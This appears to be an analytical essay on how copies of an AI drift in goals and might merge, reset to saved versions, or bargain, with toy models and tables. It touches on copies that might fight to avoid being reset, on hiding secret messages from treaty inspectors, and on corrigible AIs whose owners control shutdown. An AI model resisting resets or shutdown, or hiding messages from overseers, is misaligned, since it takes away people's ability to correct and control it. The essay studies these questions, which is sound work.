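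The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the main problem in the large companies Shah had worked for was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand, and that copies with identical goals might have the same problem. Dai answered that the copies could organise themselves into divisions that run like separate companies, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordinating them would help. Shah became more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger problem.

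AIs can also act as one without merging their goals. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* points out that copies that all obey the same person could run a large part of an economy together, even if none of them has an explicit utility function. A merger goes further by designing the successor to have one goal. Whether that goal is the same as the ancestor's depends on how the lineages drifted.

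### What averaging does to drift

A toy model illustrates this by treating each goal as a point in a space with a great many dimensions, one for each thing an AI might care about. The ancestor's goal is at the centre, and each of 100 lineages drifts 1 unit away from it in a random direction. A lineage's loss is the square of the distance between its own goal and the goal a successor pursues. If the lineages have equal shares, the total loss is lowest when the successor's goal is the average of the 100 points.

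The average lies much closer to the centre than any of the lineages do. Independent moves partly cancel, so 100 moves of 1 unit add up to only about √100 = 10 units. Dividing that by 100 puts the average about 0.1 units from the centre.

Suppose that all the lineages also drifted 0.5 units in the same direction, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Averaging leaves this shared drift at 0.5, however many lineages merge. The two kinds of drift combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so the successor ends up √(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.51 units from the ancestor.

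| Lineages that merge | Distance from the ancestor, independent drift only | Distance with a common drift of 0.5 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merger) | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Common drift seems likely, given how much training data the members of one lineage share. It would also be hard to notice, because the lineages would not disagree about it and it would never come up in a negotiation. They could find it only by comparing themselves with a saved copy of the ancestor.

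Even then, the lineages might not want to correct it. With independent drift alone, each lineage loses 0.99 if the successor has the average goal and 1.00 if it has the ancestor's. The difference is so small that they might agree to return to the ancestor's goal to avoid arguing over shares. With the common drift added, each still loses 0.99 under the average but 1.25 under the ancestor's goal, so they would all prefer the average. In this model, the lineages would willingly restore the ancestor's goal only when the average was already close to it.

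Millidge hopes for something like this cancelling of errors. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the blog version of the same keynote, suggests that people will align AIs to many different things, and that the combination may be good enough if those things overlap. This seems reasonable for mistakes that differ between AIs, but it gives no protection against a mistake they all share.

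The model also assumes that each lineage's loss grows faster the further the successor moves from its goal. If the lineages were like Ngo's Alice and Bob, who value every cake equally, the successor would serve whichever goal had the largest share instead of settling in the middle.

### Shares that follow strength

Bargaining would probably produce unequal shares. If one lineage held half the shares and the other 99 divided the rest equally, the average would lie about 0.5 units from the ancestor, no closer than the average of four lineages with equal shares.

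A worse problem arises when drift helps a lineage gain resources. Suppose half of the lineages have become 0.6 units keener on gathering resources than the ancestor was, and the other half 0.6 units less keen. If all lineages have equal shares in setting the successor's goals, the two drifts cancel. But the keener half will tend to own more. If it owns three quarters of the resources and shares are proportional to ownership, the successor will be 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3 units keener than the ancestor. Adding more lineages doesn't reduce this, since the same tendency would apply to them.

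Shares need not match ownership, because under Nash's rule they also depend on how much each side minds a war. The data-centre AI in the running example got a larger share when it stopped caring about the destruction a war would cause, so merging many lineages might also shift the average towards that indifference.

### Merging again and again

Whatever goal the successor starts with, its own copies could drift apart as they learned, and would then have to merge again.

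Suppose that in the toy model 100 copies drift for a year, merge with equal shares, and start the next year from the merged goal. Each merger brings the copies back together, but on a slightly different goal from the year before. If the copies drift independently, these changes add up slowly, because the merged goal shifts by 0.1 each year in a random direction. A common drift of 0.5 a year in a constant direction adds up much faster.

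| Years of drifting and merging | Distance from the ancestor, independent drift only | Distance with a common drift of 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 50 |

After a century the copies would still agree with each other, and would want something very different from what their ancestor wanted.

To be worthwhile, repeated mergers also have to save more than they use up. In the earlier example with steel wire and brass sheet, a merger used up 60 products from each AI and then saved it 10 a year. If the successor's copies drifted so fast that they needed a new merger of the same kind every five years, each merger would save only 50 products per AI, fewer than the 60 it used up.

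Some writers expect recombining to be far easier than that. According to the LessWrong post *Your left brain doesn’t trade with your right*, AI minds can fork and merge, and one that has mastered contract law could send the relevant parameters to the others like a file. A reader wondered whether this would still be true once AIs learn continually. Horoi and colleagues' results give that doubt some support, since most ways of merging their copies worked less well after the copies had trained separately for a long time.

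An AI whose goal was stored apart from the rest of its knowledge could avoid the problem. It could keep many backups of the goal and correct errors, as engineers do with other data, while the rest of it kept learning. Nobody has found such a separation in current networks.

Distance makes recombining even harder. Millidge adds that an AI would gain nothing by founding a distant colony if it expected the colony's values to drift, so the rate of divergence limits how large an entity with a single set of values can grow.

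### Going back to a saved copy

A lineage could delete its copies and start again from a common version instead of combining them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes this approach for emulations, programs that model a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An emulation could save its state when it was rested and at its best, then run a new copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

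The same practice limits drift, because copies that agree to deletion after a fixed time have little opportunity to change their values. Whoever relies on them can also test the saved version exhaustively, for example by watching it in staged situations, and the results apply to every copy that starts from it. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

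In the toy model with common drift, copies that reset every year are 1.12 units from the ancestor's goal just before each reset and exactly at it just after, however many years have passed. A reset is also much easier to check than a merger, because matching hashes can confirm that a machine has loaded the saved version, whereas merging AIs have to judge a new goal each time.

Resetting the copies to an earlier saved state would erase whatever they have learned since then. Shulman suggests that an emulation that needs time to study a problem could save a new state afterward and make copies from that. But the new state would preserve any drift that came with the learning.

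Dai thinks this trade-off is worse for emulations than for other AIs. A group of emulations that gives each job to the person best at it ends up with members who have different values, while copies of one AI could each learn a different job and probably keep the same values. Graham and colleagues' experiment counts somewhat against the claim about copies, because fine-tuning a model on economics alone shifted its opinions about crime and the environment.

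Copies also have to accept the reset. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a thought experiment in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. Some people might therefore not mind deletion if a recent copy carried on. An AI that has drifted may care less about survival than about its replacement wanting something else. After an hour, a copy still wants almost exactly what the saved version wants, but after ten years it might fight to avoid the reset, so resets have to come often or someone else has to enforce them.

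Competition could force lineages to change. Shulman describes a market in which emulations multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. A lineage that fell slightly behind could no longer afford to keep running. If a software change raised productivity but risked altering the values of those who adopted it, every lineage might have to adopt it to compete, including those that would rather have kept resetting to an old version. Shulman thinks emulations might form a single world power partly to escape this pressure.

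Diverged lineages could act as one without agreeing on a goal. In Shulman's scheme, each lineage contributes copies to joint teams of inspectors, who look everywhere for treaty violations. A program that all members can read protects the inspectors from tampering. Any inspector can raise the alarm, and all messages are short and public so that nobody can hide secret messages in them. The teams regularly return to a saved state, which stops them from using what they learn about a country's defences to attack it, except as punishment for breaking the treaty. Shulman thinks many lineages could combine in this way until they acted as one. Each could keep its own goal and saved version, so the arrangement would survive a good deal of disagreement, but it would have to last as long as the lineages did.

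A lineage that resets its members would also be formidable in a dispute. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for individuals who fear death, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies and might regard their loss as little different from everyday deletions. If such a lineage negotiated a merger with one whose members valued their lives, it would get the larger share under Nash's rule.

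### Three equal lineages

Two lineages can only merge with each other or stay apart, but when there are three, any two may do better by merging without the third.

Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and have 90 units of resources to divide. Any two can overpower the third, and fighting uses up no resources. An even division gives each of them 30, but A and B could join forces and take 45 each. C, left with nothing, can then offer B 50 to change sides, keeping 40 for itself. A can then offer C 45, and so on without end.

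No other division does better, because every division gives at least one lineage something, and the other two can always take it and share it, leaving both better off.

The cycle would stop if a fight destroyed enough of the 90 units, because the attackers would have less to share. An even division gives any pair 60, so a pair gains nothing by attacking if the fight would destroy 30 or more, a third of the total. If it would destroy less than 30, some pair could gain by attacking under any division. The holdings of the three possible pairs always add up to 180, so at least one pair holds 60 or less, and the attackers would have more than 60 left to share.

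Hanson posed a larger version, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six vote to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who got nothing and keep a quarter each. That new majority can break up in the same way. Hanson drew the hopeful conclusion that AIs could not settle on a replacement for a constitution they shared with humans, but Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on it.

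The third lineage can be safe if the other two look ahead. Suppose the three have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. If the two stronger ones destroyed the weakest, the strongest could then turn on its partner. The second strongest can foresee this, so it refuses to join the attack. The weaker partner in any other pair has the same reason to refuse. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin found that a group of three rulers can be stable for this reason, provided that none of them is stronger than the other two combined.

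A merger would take this protection away. If the lineages with 5 and 4 merged before attacking, neither would have to fear the other, and the third would face an opponent with three times its strength. The third also could not break the alliance with a better offer, because neither partner would still exist separately to accept it. The cycle of offers would therefore end with the first completed merger, and each lineage would want to be part of it, which could lead them to rush the inspections that a safe merger depends on.

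All three lineages could instead merge at once. They would still have to agree on each lineage's share of the merged goal, and any two could threaten to merge without the third. They might therefore reach a single goal whose terms depended largely on which lineages had talked to each other first.

### Holdouts and the last two blocs

If a merger needs everyone's consent, any lineage can block it. Suppose ten lineages would gain 100 units in total, but only if all join. If they all sign at the same moment and share equally, each gets 10. If nine have already committed and negotiate with the tenth as a group, the tenth gets half the gain, or 50, under Nash's rule. Each lineage would therefore prefer to sign last, so perhaps none would sign first.

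Dai's rule for a safe handover, under which the successor pursues the joint goal only if everyone hands over, would protect the early signers' resources but would not stop the last signer from demanding better terms. The others could threaten to merge without it, which would weaken its position, but the population would remain divided if it still refused. Some members might be unable to take part, such as a stolen copy or one running on a machine nobody remembers.

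Competition might eventually make holdouts unimportant. Dai and Shah debated a similar question about countries that might refuse to let one AI run the whole economy. Shah asked what would make the less efficient countries disappear if nobody attacked them. Dai answered that they could survive, but would keep falling behind in resources and bargaining power until they had little say in how the universe turned out. A holdout lineage might end up the same way, although this would take a long time. A holdout that grew quickly might instead overtake the merged AI.

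In 2008 Dai suggested that mergers might stop at two groups if minds could merge only by rewriting themselves while a trusted third party checked. Eight such minds could form four groups and then two, with another group refereeing each merger, but no third group would be left to referee a merger of the last two.

Merging might even stop at three groups. The third group would have to referee a merger between the other two, but it would be outnumbered once they united, so it would have a reason to report falsely that one of them had cheated. Secure joint construction needs no referee and would get past both limits if it works. Otherwise, the last groups might have to settle for exchanging inspectors under a treaty, as in Shulman's scheme. They could then act together on whatever the treaty covered, but they would still have two or three separate goals.

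### AIs that answer to different owners

Everything so far assumes that the AIs are free to merge, but a corrigible AI may not be, as Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Its makers would want to be able to correct or shut down any successor it built, and the other AI may be controlled by someone else or by no one.

Suppose a hospital group owns the drug-research AI and a cloud company owns the data-centre AI. If only the hospital group can shut down the successor, the cloud company loses control of everything its AI handed over. If either owner can shut it down, each has power over the other's property. If both must agree, neither can stop the successor without the other's consent when something goes wrong.

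The problem gets worse as more owners join. Suppose each owner has an independent 5% chance of wanting a shutdown in any given year.

| Owners | Chance of a shutdown in a year if any one owner can order it | Chance if all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 99.4% | Practically zero |

The owners could look for something in between, such as a majority vote, or a rule that any owner can pause the successor but all must approve changes to it. Corrigible AIs might therefore still be able to merge. But Dai's argument suggests that their owners would have to negotiate the terms, much as shareholders approve a company merger, and that the AIs could not reach a deal on their own and remain corrigible.

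Ownership can also divide a lineage that has not drifted. Two identical copies that each try to serve their own owner will pursue different goals whenever their owners' goals differ. Anthropic's three copies of one Claude model came into conflict because their instructions differed. Averaging the copies' parameters would have produced the same model without resolving the conflict.

### What near-copies would gain

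Even AIs that are free to merge may see little point in it while their goals are still close, as Lee and colleagues' results on pooling also suggest. In the toy model, if two lineages are 2 units apart, each loses 4 if the other gets its way completely and 1 if they merge at the midpoint, so merging can reduce its loss by up to 3. If they are only 0.2 units apart, those losses are 0.04 and 0.01, and merging can reduce its loss by at most 0.03. Making the difference between their goals ten times smaller makes the possible benefit of merging a hundred times smaller, but the work of building and checking a successor would probably not shrink by as much.

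Near-copies can also trust much of what they tell each other. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this in 1982 with a model in which one party knows a number between 0 and 1 and the other has to act on it. The informed party wants the other to act as if the number were slightly higher, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If it wants the other to overshoot by 0.1, it can credibly convey only whether the number is in a low range or a high one. If it wants an overshoot of 0.01, it can convey which of seven ranges the number is in, and with 0.001, which of twenty-two. So as their goals converge, the two parties can get closer, without merging, to the full honesty that Dai expects of exact copies.

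Near-copies have reason to make a deal early mainly because it will be harder later. Just after a model splits into copies, none of them knows which will grow strong or what it will come to want. Each has the same prospects, so they could all accept equal shares in any future merger, or a fixed schedule for returning to a saved version. Ten years later, the drug-research AI and the data-centre AI would know which of them had done better, and the stronger one would have a reason to ask for more. An early agreement would help only if it could bind the AIs that the copies later became, including any that no longer cared about keeping it.
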